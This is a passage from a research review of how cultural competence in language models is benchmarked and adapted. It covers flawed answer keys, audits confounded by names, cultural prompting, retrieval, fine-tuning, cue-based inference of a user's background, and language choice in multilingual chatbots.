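Khan and colleagues also asked whether agreement with a country on some values predicts agreement on others. They grouped 65 countries using all six of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, then again using only some of them. With one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. This was true of both the models and human survey data, so it is a problem with short surveys in general.

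Telling the models to answer as people from a particular country didn't help much. With one published prompt, the gap between the models' answers and human answers was about six times the gap between different countries' answers. A prompt tuned on real answers reduced it to about twice the gap between countries.

Earlier work found that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of countries when the model had to choose a side, but when they added a neutral option, the model chose it every time. The ranking therefore depended on the answer format. This doesn't prove that the model was impartial, since a trained habit of picking the safe answer would produce the same result.

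Some results are less fragile. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their study with a reworded question and with a scale from 0 to 100, and all four models still underestimated the differences between societies. Their questions were about what people in a society think, and a model's answers to such questions may be more stable than its answers when asked for its own opinion.

### Flaws in the answer keys

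A benchmark can give stable results and still have a bad answer key. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 prominent benchmarks and found that most treat culture as a set of facts or as attitudes that a survey can capture. They identified six recurring flaws. The counts below come from their summary table, which has 21 entries.

| Flaw | Entries marked |
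|---|---|
| Material comes from sites such as Reddit, X and Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | 20 |
| A few annotators stand in for a whole group | 16 |
| Survey scales or yes/no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 |
| Countries stand in for cultures | 6 |
| The key assumes that members of a culture agree | 6 |
| Questions leave out the social and historical context | 4 |

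The SeaExam benchmark puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Another benchmark, Social Chemistry 101, collects people's varied reasons for their judgements but treats the most common judgement as correct.

Basing the answer key on the majority view of annotators can encourage stereotyping. If 60% of annotators say that a behaviour is acceptable, the key lists it as acceptable, and a model loses marks for an answer that would suit the other 40%. Developers who train a model to do well on such a test reward it for treating the majority view as everyone's view.

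The review is a position paper, and its counts are the researchers' own judgements about benchmarks they picked by hand. The broad pattern is more reliable than any single entry, because the text and table don't always agree. For instance, the researchers criticise BBQ, a test of social bias, for leaving out social history, but they don't mark it for missing context in the table.

### When names pass for understanding

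Audits examine what models write and so need no answer key, but auditors must still decide what counts as a sign of culture. *Beyond Surface Cues* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) shows how easily that decision can go wrong. It covers 89,253 outputs in English, French and Chinese from 12 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. The French outputs come from nine of the models.

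The researchers chose 18 occupations, such as nurse, lawyer and chef. For each one, the models completed a sentence with a gendered word and wrote stories and news reports. The researchers then asked three questions about the results.

The first question was whether the models reproduced gender stereotypes. The stereotype score is the share of outputs that give an occupation its stereotypical gender minus the share that give it the other one. If 40 of 50 characters in an occupation associated with women are women and 10 are men, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In English, models scored 0.5 to 0.8 on sentence completion, 0.1 to 0.4 on stories and about zero on news, so an audit of English news reports alone would have found almost no stereotyping. In Chinese, they scored between 0.2 and 0.7 across all three tasks, and the scores for different tasks overlapped a lot. In French, the tasks differed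 mainly in their overall gender balance, with stories favouring men and the other two tasks favouring women.

Feng and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify a character's gender from the text, with and without names and directly gendered words. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the full text, the classifier was nearly perfect in every language. Without those words, its score fell to 0.63 for English stories and 0.67 for Chinese ones but stayed at 0.99 for French ones, because French grammar still marks gender in other words.

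For the last question, on culture, an automated system picked out 4,562 cultural markers, such as Thanksgiving, croissants and Grandma Li, from the stories and news reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each marker's relevance to English-, French- and Chinese-linked settings on a scale from 1 to 7. In every language and genre, the markers scored highest for the setting linked to the language of the request, 2.4 to 4.8 points above the average for the other two. Taken alone, this looks like good evidence that models adapt their content to their readers.

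The researchers checked it by training another classifier to identify the language each marker came from, while they removed surface clues step by step.

| Version of the marker | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.1% |
| Translated into English | 72.1% |
| Translated, with names replaced by the word "entity" | 55.8% |
| Guessing among three languages | 33.3% |

About two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over guessing disappeared. Much of what had looked like cultural content was wording and names.

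A model can get cultural features such as names right without understanding anything about the people involved. Chinese text contains many Chinese names, so a model that has learned to continue Chinese text will produce them. If someone renamed Ms. Brown "Grandma Li" in an American story and left the plot alone, a grader looking for Chinese features would find one. An audit that counts such features will reward this kind of tokenism.

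The remaining 55.8% is well above chance, so some differences in content survived the masking. Stock foods and festivals could account for a good part of these differences, so they don't necessarily show understanding. "Croissant", for example, is not a name, so it would probably remain in the text and still point to French.

The cultural part of the audit also rests on a small share of the material, since only 6.6% of the stories and news reports contained a marker that passed the filter. The rest may have had little specifically cultural content, or the system may have missed it. The human checks didn't measure how often it did. Native speakers endorsed 80% of the decisions to include a marker, but their relevance ratings came within two points of the automated ones only 64% of the time. All three languages are high-resource, and the researchers translated single markers instead of whole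 stories.

Names can mislead both models and auditors about a person's culture. *Presumed Cultural Identity*, by Pawar, Arora and colleagues, found that models make strong assumptions about a user's culture when the prompt includes the user's name.

### Similar answers in different languages

Another audit compared models' interpretations of stories with those of human readers. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three people per language then wrote a moral for each summary, for a total of 588 morals. Readers can reasonably disagree about a story's moral. For example, they may take the fable of the ant and the grasshopper to mean that hard work pays off, or that people with plenty should share.

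The researchers told models to answer as native speakers from the relevant country. The story morals written by GPT-4o (a 2024 model) and Gemini 2.5 Flash were closer to individual human answers than those answers were to one another. In a survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition. But the models' morals varied much less from language to language than the human ones did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

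The morals that people wrote differed little between cultures. Two people who shared a language wrote only slightly more similar morals than two who didn't (a difference of 0.011 against a baseline of 0.42), and this could have been chance. Most of the variety that the models lost was therefore between individuals. Giving each country its own style of moral would not restore that variety and might add a stereotype.

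### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to grade a model's reasons as well as its verdict. Vo and Koyejo (2026), in *CURE*, tried this with ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on four sets of scenarios. Each model first judged whether a behaviour was acceptable, then in a separate run also explained its judgement in two to four sentences. GPT-5 scored the explanations from 0 to 1 on a different quality for each set:

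- Coverage, or whether the explanation includes the main parts of the norm, ranged from 0.40 to 0.55.
- Specificity, or whether it reflects the person's subgroup and not just the country, ranged from 0.39 to 0.58.
- Connotation, or whether it interprets a cultural symbol correctly, ranged from 0.54 to 0.79.
- Coherence, or whether it connects the person, the situation and the norm, ranged from 0.30 to 0.81.

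These scores show that a model can give the right verdict for incomplete reasons. Three people also graded 400 of the responses, and their ratings correlated fairly well with GPT-5's (0.72 to 0.81), although about a fifth of the cases produced large disagreements.

Vo and Koyejo also argue that tests without explanations overestimate cultural competence, but their evidence is mixed. Without explanations, verdicts were usually more accurate when every item counted equally, but less accurate when every answer category counted equally. They say the four qualities are independent, but each was measured on a different dataset, so differences between the datasets could explain why the qualities appear independent. Specificity gives credit for referring to a person's ethnicity, religion or region, so it could reward an explanation that attributes someone's behaviour to their ethnicity when the real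 reason is something else.

Dev and colleagues, a team at Google, propose splitting cultural intelligence into three abilities that researchers can test separately. Sensing means noticing whether culture matters to a request, as it does for a question about a typical breakfast but not for one about the boiling point of water. Scoping means working out which culture is relevant, for example when someone with an American internet address calls their home a "flat". Fluency means answering with accurate knowledge, a range of perspectives and a suitable tone. Separate tests would help developers locate a failure, since a model that misses a cultural cue needs a different fix from one that lacks cultural knowledge. The framework is a plan for future measurement, so it doesn't yet show that the three abilities can be separated in practice.

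Oh and colleagues make a broader proposal, that researchers examine the cultural assumptions behind every part of an evaluation, including tests that seem neutral. In Korea, for example, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season, which a grader used to American business writing might mark down as padding. Human ratings have a similar problem, because Chinese and Japanese raters tend to favour the middle of a scale while Americans readily give high scores. Oh and colleagues recommend designing tests with the communities concerned, but their position paper doesn't test whether such evaluations predict better results for users.

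### From scores to use

People usually ask a chatbot for help with a task, such as writing a speech or choosing a gift, rather than for a list of their country's taboos, so the model has to detect any cultural problem without being prompted. Choi and colleagues found that the ten leading models they tested recognised the problem 83.2% of the time on average when a short question focused on the sensitive act, but only 49.9% of the time when the same sensitivity was a detail in a larger task. Every model did worse on the larger tasks.

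*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. In English, it answered 77% of questions about taboos correctly but produced harmful or offensive content in response to 82% of trap questions. It also failed 21% of the questions testing for over-sensitivity. A high score on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will apply the same information in other responses.

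Low scores are more informative. Suppose a clinic in Ankara is choosing a model for a patient chatbot. Mistral Large 3 detected 3% of the embedded problems for Türkiye, which is a good reason to choose another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, at 64% to 54%, is much less useful. With 100 scenarios per country, the margin of error on that gap is roughly 14 percentage points, and probably more because the scenarios cover only 20 sensitivities. These include gifts, funerals and forms of address, few of which come up in questions about prescriptions.

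The clinic would also need to know whether patients understand the advice, follow it when it is right and are better off as a result. AlKhamissi and colleagues say they did not study this and call the long-term benefit of better cultural benchmarks an open question. The clinic could learn more by collecting questions from its own patients, including those who don't share the majority's habits, and asking the patients to judge the replies.

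## Experiments that adapt a model to a culture

A clinic that can't find a suitable model can try to adapt one. The cheapest way is to change the prompt. Other ways are to have the model look up local information before it answers, or to fine-tune it on local examples. Most experiments on these methods check whether a model's answers move closer to a reference for a country, such as survey averages or a list of norms. As with benchmarks, matching the reference doesn't rule out stereotyping, and few of the experiments measure stereotyping separately.

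### Cultural prompting

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten survey questions. They plotted the answers on a map of national values whose axes run from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular. For each of 107 countries and territories, they then told the models to answer as an average person born and living there. They scored each model by the distance on the map between its answers and the country's survey results.

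Cultural prompting, which tells a model to answer as someone from a given country, reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the survey results from 2.42 to 1.57. With the three newest models, it brought the answers closer to the survey results for 71% to 81% of countries. The distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance for Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and for Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. GPT-4o's default answers were almost the same as those of real Finns. Stereotyping could explain why the prompt made them much worse, but so could other errors, and the study didn't test for stereotyping.

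Those models are now old, and survey answers are an unreliable measure because they can change with the order of the options. Results for newer models are also uneven. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared models with survey values from six countries. Cultural prompting reduced GPT-5's distance from India's values by about a third but barely changed its distance from Japan's or Iran's. With the prompt for Iran, GPT-5 was much closer to China's values (84 points away) than to Iran's (203). Prompting reduced DeepSeek V3.1's distance from Japan's values from 252 to 98 but increased its distance from France's from 153 to 209.

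Better-worded prompts help only sometimes. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for cultural prompts. For two families of open models, only one version of the software consistently beat prompts written by hand. With the largest of these models, alignment shifted by 4.29 for Jordan but only 0.14 for the United States. Cultural prompting seems to help most where a model's default is furthest from local values, although it can fail there too, as it did for Taiwan.

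Naming a more specific group in the prompt may not make a model's estimates much more accurate. Eriksson and colleagues used a survey of everyday norms in which most respondents were students, so they asked GPT-5 to estimate the views of university students instead of people in general. Across 54 societies, the correlation between GPT-5's estimates and the students' real ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

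Prompting in the local language did a little better. In a test with 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and made the estimates for different societies less alike. The researchers then tried every combination of four societies and four languages. The extra differences between societies matched the survey better in two of the four models. In the other two, the local language made societies look more distinct without making the estimates more accurate, which is closer to stereotyping than to knowledge.

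### How prompts change advice

Developers often tell a model to answer as a native speaker of some language, which is easier than working in that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether the two approaches produce the same advice. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions from an online forum about work, friends, relationships and family. For each of 12 languages, a model either answered a translated question in that language or answered the English question in English as a "native speaker". They then translated the answers written in other languages into English and compared them with the persona answers.

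The native-speaker persona produced more words of friendliness and support, but its advice was less concrete, less attentive to the other person's feelings and less helpful for planning what to do. The persona also favoured confrontation more when the models had to choose a course of action. In one case, a user's boyfriend always responded to criticism by saying he hadn't meant to do it. In Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested explaining that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When posing as a Korean speaker in English, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

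Advice with more social signals and less substance is roughly what tokenism would look like. But GPT-4o did much of the grading, and no speakers of these languages said which answers they would prefer. The study shows that the shortcut changes the advice, but not which version suits Koreans better.

Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, studied a case where adaptation could affect someone's health. They gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who couldn't concentrate and had no energy. The model had to respond as someone who grew up in either China or the United States, and the prompt was in either Chinese or English. It then rated, from 0 to 100, how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist. Each model gave 100 sets of ratings for each of the four combinations of culture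 and language.

ChatGPT's average rating for recommending a therapist was 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, while DeepSeek's was 70 in English and 46 in Chinese. The assigned culture made no significant difference to ChatGPT's recommendation, but DeepSeek was more likely to recommend a therapist when it was given the American role. DeepSeek's reported averages imply that its rating for the same message was about 73 with an American role in English and 36 with a Chinese role in Chinese.

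Ratings of depression were also higher in English, by less than two points for ChatGPT. DeepSeek gave a rating of exactly 40 whenever the prompt was in Chinese, which the researchers couldn't explain.

Earlier research found that Chinese-English bilinguals had more positive attitudes to mental health issues when they read about them in English. The models reproduced this difference, so they did well by the usual standard of alignment. But advice that follows the local stigma could delay treatment for a depressed user in Shanghai. The experiment used one short message and numerical ratings, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real conversation.

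### Inferring a background from cues

People rarely tell a chatbot where they are from. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models can infer this from a conversation and use it in their answers. The dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 conversations set in ten countries: Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each conversation ends with a question about a picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. In the main test, the researchers scored only whether the answer used the right unit, such as Celsius for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American.

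The conversations come in six versions:

- the final question with no conversation before it
- a conversation with no cultural cues
- a conversation cut off after one cue, such as the name of a French online shop
- a conversation cut off after two cues
- a full conversation containing both cues
- a full conversation in which the user names their country but gives no other cues

Cues often leave some doubt, so Miao and colleagues describe an ideal answer that averages over the user's possible backgrounds:

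*P*(answer | conversation) = Σ *P*(answer | conversation, background) × *P*

The sum covers all possible backgrounds. Suppose the cues make it 60% likely that the user is American, 30% British and 10% Indian. Americans and Britons both measure road speeds in miles per hour, so that unit has a probability of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Only Americans use Fahrenheit, so it has a probability of 0.6. A model can therefore assign a high probability to the right unit for speed even when the user's country is uncertain.

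The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. With one cue, the best model in each family identified the user's country about 80% of the time, and with two cues it was almost always right. Accuracy on units rose much more slowly. The models had the necessary information about the user but often failed to apply it.

Telling a model to work out the user's background before answering largely fixed this. The best models then did at least as well on units as they had on identifying the country. Smaller models improved less. Step-by-step reasoning without any mention of culture also helped, but not as much.

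With no cues, models that guessed a country usually guessed the United States, yet they mostly gave measurements in metric units. Prices were an exception, and Gemini gave all of them in dollars.

### Why units are a safe test and norms are not

In the averaging formula, the first term is the probability that an answer suits the user if the model has identified the user's background correctly. For units of measurement, this probability is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so a model that identifies the country will almost always get the unit right. Norms vary more within a country. If 70% of people in a country want relatives involved in medical decisions, a model that assumes this of everyone there will be wrong for the other 30%, even if it is certain of the country. A wrong unit is also easier to notice and correct than a wrong assumption about someone's family.

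Units vary a little too. Some human annotators gave room sizes in *jō* for Japan or *pyeong* for South Korea, which weren't in the answer key. The researchers left out British distances and room sizes because people in Britain mix metric and imperial units.

CAPRI also includes expressions with no correct answer, such as whether 6 p.m. counts as afternoon or evening. For these, the researchers measured only how often a model's answers differed between countries. Extra cues and instructions to reason about the user's background generally made the answers differ more often. The test can't show whether the increase reflects good adaptation or stereotyping.

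*CCBENCH* tests models on 60 simulated patients from six cultures, each with 52 health questions. Each patient follows some of their group's norms and avoids others. The benchmark gives each model two scores. The follow rate is how often the advice accommodates a norm that the patient follows, and the avoid rate is how often it respects a patient's choice not to follow one. The table shows GPT-5.2's results.

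| What GPT-5.2 received | Follow rate | Avoid rate |
|---|---|---|
| The health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| The question and past conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| The same, with instructions to reason about cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| The question and a list of the person's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% |

The researchers describe a high avoid rate as resistance to stereotyping, but GPT-5.2's avoid rate was 47.3% before it had any information about the person. Generic advice that never mentions a norm will often suit someone who doesn't follow that norm. Most of the apparent resistance therefore comes from ignoring culture, and the conversations added only about four points.

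Reasoning in steps, which worked very well for units, raised the follow rate by less than four percentage points. Even when given a list of the person's norms, GPT-5.2 accommodated fewer than a quarter of those the person followed, so inferring the norms was only part of the difficulty. The percentages are rough because the automated grader agreed with each of two human graders only 62% to 64% of the time.

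### Names as cues

A name is one of the weakest cues to someone's culture, but chatbots often have access to one because users sign emails or the system stores it. Pawar and colleagues added 900 first names from 30 countries to questions about food, clothing and traditions. They measured how much adding a name changed how often answers presumed a particular culture. East Asian and Russian names had strong effects, while Swiss, Canadian and Swedish names had weak or negative ones.

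Names that several countries share caused the clearest errors. For "Jun", the measured bias was 19.5% towards Japan, 10.1% towards China and 2.8% towards the Philippines. A Filipino called Jun who asked for dinner ideas would be more likely to get Japanese suggestions than Filipino ones. For "Maria", the bias was 11.5% towards Mexico and 0.8% towards Portugal. The study tested models from 2024 or early 2025 and used only English prompts.

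A model's answer can change for reasons other than the person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. The prompts signalled that a user was Black or White through a name, a dialect, past conversations or an explicit label. None of the questions had a correct answer that depended on race.

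All the cues changed the answers, but the changes depended more on the type of cue than on the group. The changes for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the cue type was the same, compared with only 0.66 for the same group across different cue types. Researchers who test only names could therefore mistake the effect of adding a name for adaptation to a group.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, by Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, compared six kinds of cue in seven models. The results were more alike overall, but the choice of cue could still change a study's conclusions about bias. Both studies suggest that developers should test several cues before claiming that a system adapts to a group.

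### Looking things up

Retrieval gives a model relevant text before it answers. In *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues (2025) compared retrieval from Google search with retrieval from a database they built from four collections of cultural information. They tested the database with small models from Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, but could test Google search only with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

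Search improved Gemini's scores on multiple-choice questions about everyday life and social norms. On questions about Ethiopia, its accuracy rose from 60% to 74%. Gemini had picked Real Madrid as Ethiopia's most popular sports team, but with search it chose "coffee", which refers to the Ethiopian Coffee club. The database gave mixed results because it lacked many facts and often returned text about the right country but the wrong situation.

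The researchers also measured stereotyping with about 4,600 questions that described a person by a single trait, such as being "a fighter", and asked for the person's nationality. The only correct answer was that there was no way to tell. Gemini chose the stereotyped country significantly more often with search than without it, as one would expect from Zhou and colleagues' argument about mined cultural facts.

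Finally, 90 people from ten countries rated stories that Gemini had set in their own country. Neither search nor the database significantly improved their ratings of how culturally informed the stories were. A story set in Mexico mentioned more local dishes and games with retrieval than without it. But with search, the model sometimes summarised a topic instead of telling a story, and raters gave those versions lower scores. Overall, search improved the model's quiz results and made it more likely to stereotype, but did not significantly improve its stories for people from the culture. The tests used small models from 2024, so the sizes of these effects may have changed.

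### Fine-tuning on cultural data

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the prompt needn't mention a culture. *CultureConverse* fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and SEA-LION v4 8B, on simulated conversations from East and Southeast Asia. To produce good examples, it gave the assistant in those conversations information that it wouldn't normally have, including the user's identity, goals and taboos. The training data consisted of 27,860 conversations with perfect scores.

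On a five-point scale of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the two models' averages rose by only 0.03 to 0.09, depending on the model and language. In English, Llama's helpfulness score rose by 0.36, but its honesty score fell by 0.11. Accuracy on other cultural quizzes rose by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 mini wrote both sides of the training conversations and also graded the results, so some of the gain may reflect a grading bias toward its own style.

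The team call this a proof of feasibility, and they warn that identity labels could reduce varied communities to stereotypes. They didn't measure whether the trained models stereotyped more. GPT-5 mini gave less help to users from some minorities, such as Tamil Hindus, and models trained on its conversations could have the same weakness.

In *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling*, Han, So and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on 1,558 pairs of diary entries and replies. Real users of a Korean journaling app had written the entries, and mental health professionals had revised AI-drafted replies to them. Ten psychiatrists then rated the replies that these models and GPT-4o wrote to 50 new entries, without being told which model wrote which. The table compares GPT-4o with the best of the three fine-tuned models, SKT A.X 4.0 Light,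 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Korean model | GPT-4o | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural appropriateness | 3.30 | 3.29 | No |
| Supportiveness | 3.39 | 3.45 | No |
| Individualization | 3.31 | 3.44 | Yes |
| Safety | 3.11 | 3.33 | Yes |

A small model that a hospital can run on its own computers, without sending out patients' diaries, came close to a much larger one on two of the four qualities. But the psychiatrists didn't rate the models without fine-tuning, so the study can't show how much the Korean data helped. SKT had already optimised the small model for Korean. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might have done better.

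The psychiatrists didn't rate stereotyping. The closest quality they rated was individualization, or how well a reply addresses what the person wrote. The Korean model did slightly worse on it. Women wrote at least 26 of the 28 diaries behind the test entries, so even a good score would be weak evidence about Korean men.

The safety figures are also inconsistent. The researchers report an average safety rating of 3.33 for GPT-4o, but they also report that 86% of its ratings were 4 or 5, which would put the average at 3.58 or higher. GPT-4o is ahead either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain. The raters were professionals rather than the app's users, whereas in another experiment refugees themselves rated therapy texts that AI had adapted.

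*Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model* (Ismail, Ahmad Azman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in English and Malay for medical students learning to question patients. Senior doctors reviewed 59,184 AI-generated exchanges before training, but only an automated judge scored the finished model. The doctors checked for relevance, accuracy, clarity, completeness and human-likeness, and a stereotyped patient might meet all five criteria.

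### Stereotypes in synthetic data

Much of this work uses conversations and scenarios written by AI, so any stereotypes in them can end up in both the training and the tests. For *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026), Gemini wrote 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, based on norms that people had collected. Raters from each culture checked 20 scenarios set in their own culture. They found 96% of the 100 scenarios acceptable and plausible, and 90% free of stereotyping.

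Most of the ten flagged scenarios depicted Japanese women's roles. If "most" means more than half, at least six of the 20 Japanese scenarios in the sample, or 30%, contained a stereotype. A good overall figure can therefore hide a serious problem for one group. The researchers left fixing such scenarios to future work.

One experiment used scenarios to test whether small models can learn norms from experience. A model pursued a goal, such as winning someone's cooperation, in conversation with a character who would grant it only if the model respected an unstated norm. After each conversation, the model received a score for its behaviour. In the more successful version, it then wrote down what it had learned and consulted these notes in similar situations. The notes generally helped the models follow the norms, and the lessons carried over to some new settings.

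The prompt doesn't give the learning model a cultural identity, and the model can improve without a list of facts about a country. But a note such as "always present business cards with both hands" is still a generalisation, and the model may apply it to someone who doesn't care about the custom. This error can't show up in the scores because the characters in the test uphold their culture's norms.

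### Comparing the methods

| Method | Accuracy | Stereotyping | Dependence on a country label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural prompting | Better for most countries, worse for some | Not measured | High, because the prompt names the country |
| Prompting in the local language | Modest gains on everyday norms | Not measured | Lower, but language becomes the proxy |
| Reasoning from cues | Large gains on units, small gains on norms | Little change in the avoid rate | The model infers a label or the person's own habits |
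| Web search | Better on quizzes, no clear gain in stories | Worse | High in these tests, where most questions named a country |
| Fine-tuning | Small gains, or scores near GPT-4o's | Not measured | The label is built into the choice of training data |
| Memory of past conversations | Generally better at following norms | Not measured in the model's behaviour | Low, but lessons from one person may be applied to another |

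The experiments in the table used different models and tests, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. They show that higher accuracy isn't evidence of less stereotyping. Search, the only method in the table tested directly for stereotyped judgements about nationality, improved factual scores but made those judgements more common.

Removing the country's name from the prompt isn't enough either, because a model can infer the country from a shop or a first name and then apply the same generalisation. It matters more whether the model changes its answer when the person departs from the norm. The clinic in Ankara could test this with pairs of invented patients from the same neighbourhood, one who wants a daughter to attend every appointment and one who wants the diagnosis kept private.

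## Studies of which language people and systems use

The clinic in Ankara probably has patients who speak Kurdish or Arabic better than Turkish. It could add both languages to its chatbot's menu in an afternoon, but this would be symbolic unless those patients could describe a symptom in their own language and get an answer as good as the Turkish one.

### How a listed language can fail

The simplest way to add a language to a system is to translate only the text users see. *AI Prototyper* (Salangsingha, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a written description of a screen, such as a login page, into an editable mock-up. The tool uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, and Malayalam is one of the four languages the researchers list. When they tried it, the Malayalam labels were English words in Malayalam script, which a reader could sound out but would need some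 English to understand. Component names stay in English in every language because the drawing software finds them by matching English text. Only one native speaker tested each language, so the study illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

ServiceNow's commercial help-desk chatbot uses the same design in conversation. According to *Using language detection and dynamic machine translation in Virtual Agent*, product documentation from March 2025, the chatbot detects the language of a user's first message and can offer to switch to it. If the user accepts, it translates the message into the system's default language, finds a matching help topic and translates the topic into the user's language. This can work well when the translation is good, but the search can't use any detail lost in translation. The chatbot doesn't translate search results. It also checks the language only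 once, so if an employee with an English profile opens with "hello" and then explains the problem in Spanish, the chatbot replies that it didn't understand.

Newer chatbots built on language models can change language at any point, but they often pick the wrong one. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from late 2025, on prompts that mixed Korean and English. People who mix languages seldom say which one they want back. Users specified it in only 45 of 335 real Korean-English conversations, but the context usually makes it clear. For example, someone who pastes in an English essay and asks in Korean for corrections wants the essay back in English, while someone who asks in Korean for a summary wants it in Korean.

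The models replied in the language that native speakers expected 61% to 86% of the time when a sentence in one language contained a few words of the other. When the instruction and the pasted text were in different languages, the rate was 58% to 68%. When told which language to reply in, the models almost always did, so they could write both languages but often failed to identify the expected one. Training on about 1,000 examples substantially reduced the errors.

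Surprisingly, when the models replied in the wrong language, they mostly used the other language instead of English. When an English sentence contained some Chinese, GPT-5.1 replied in English only 8.8% of the time. The models seemed to rely on superficial cues, such as the language of the last word. Bilingual users may stop using Chinese words in English questions if a single one can lead to a reply in Chinese.

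A model can reply in the user's language and still give a worse answer. RealKM's *Are chatbots widening the digital language gap?* summarises experiments by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who gave models conflicting news stories in several languages. The models tended to repeat the story written in the language of the question. When there was no story in that language, they usually relied on the English one.

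*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) warns that a model that infers the user's country from the language of a question can give advice that doesn't apply. For example, a Turkish speaker in Berlin who asks in Turkish about sick pay could get a fluent summary of Turkish law. Improving the model's Turkish wouldn't fix this, and the user might reasonably conclude that German is the safer language to ask in.

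### How users adjust

*From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) reports on students in China, Japan and Mongolia. The Japanese students mostly used ChatGPT and mostly wrote to it in Japanese. The Mongolian students also relied on global systems, but several said they got more complete or reliable answers in English or Korean than in Mongolian, and one had switched mainly to English for this reason.

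*WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) describes a workshop in Montréal where residents and professionals used an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to design public spaces. Participants discussed their ideas in French but typed the prompts in English because the generator gave more accurate pictures that way. They sometimes settled for simpler English words when they couldn't express a local reference. The organisers acknowledge that their own guidance to talk in any language and prompt in English probably contributed to this.

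A system can also make other languages less visible to its users. In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, mainly for people in Pakistan and Sudan and African communities in the United States. The chatbot offered lists of questions that other people had asked, but the lists could include only English questions. Just 2% of typed questions were in other languages, such as Arabic and Urdu. This figure is weak evidence of demand for other languages, because the researchers recruited only English speakers. A more revealing finding is that people who used another language first asked the chatbot whether it understood that language.

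### Four languages in Curaçao and Aruba

In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can use any of their languages. The study covers Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole every day. The Creole is called Papiamentu on Curaçao and Papiamento on Aruba, and the researchers write Papiamentu/o for both. It is a low-resource language, with roughly 250,000 to 350,000 speakers and a different spelling on each island.

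Between April and June 2026, 42 university students each had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, the first about their studies and career plans and the second about local food and traditions. Eighteen students talked to GPT-5.5 and 24 to Llama 4 Maverick. The chatbot always opened in English, but the researchers told students they could reply in any language and switch whenever they liked. Because models are bad at guessing which language a user expects, the researchers instructed the chatbot to reply in the language of the student's latest message.

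The researchers predicted that students would use more Dutch and English when talking about university and more Papiamentu/o and Spanish when talking about local culture. The table shows the average share of each student's messages.

| Group | Languages | University chat | Culture chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 students | Dutch or English | 78% | 67% |
| All 42 students | Papiamentu/o or Spanish | 15% | 24% |
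| GPT-5.5 (18 students) | Dutch or English | 92% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 (18 students) | Papiamentu/o or Spanish | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (24 students) | Dutch or English | 68% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (24 students) | Papiamentu/o or Spanish | 24% | 25% |

English was the most common language in both conversations. The rise in Papiamentu/o and Spanish from 15% to 24% was not statistically significant across all 42 students. It was significant in the GPT-5.5 sessions, while the Llama group barely changed. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 encourages people to use Papiamentu/o, because the researchers didn't assign models at random. Students used whichever model was running in their session, and the two groups already differed in the first conversation.

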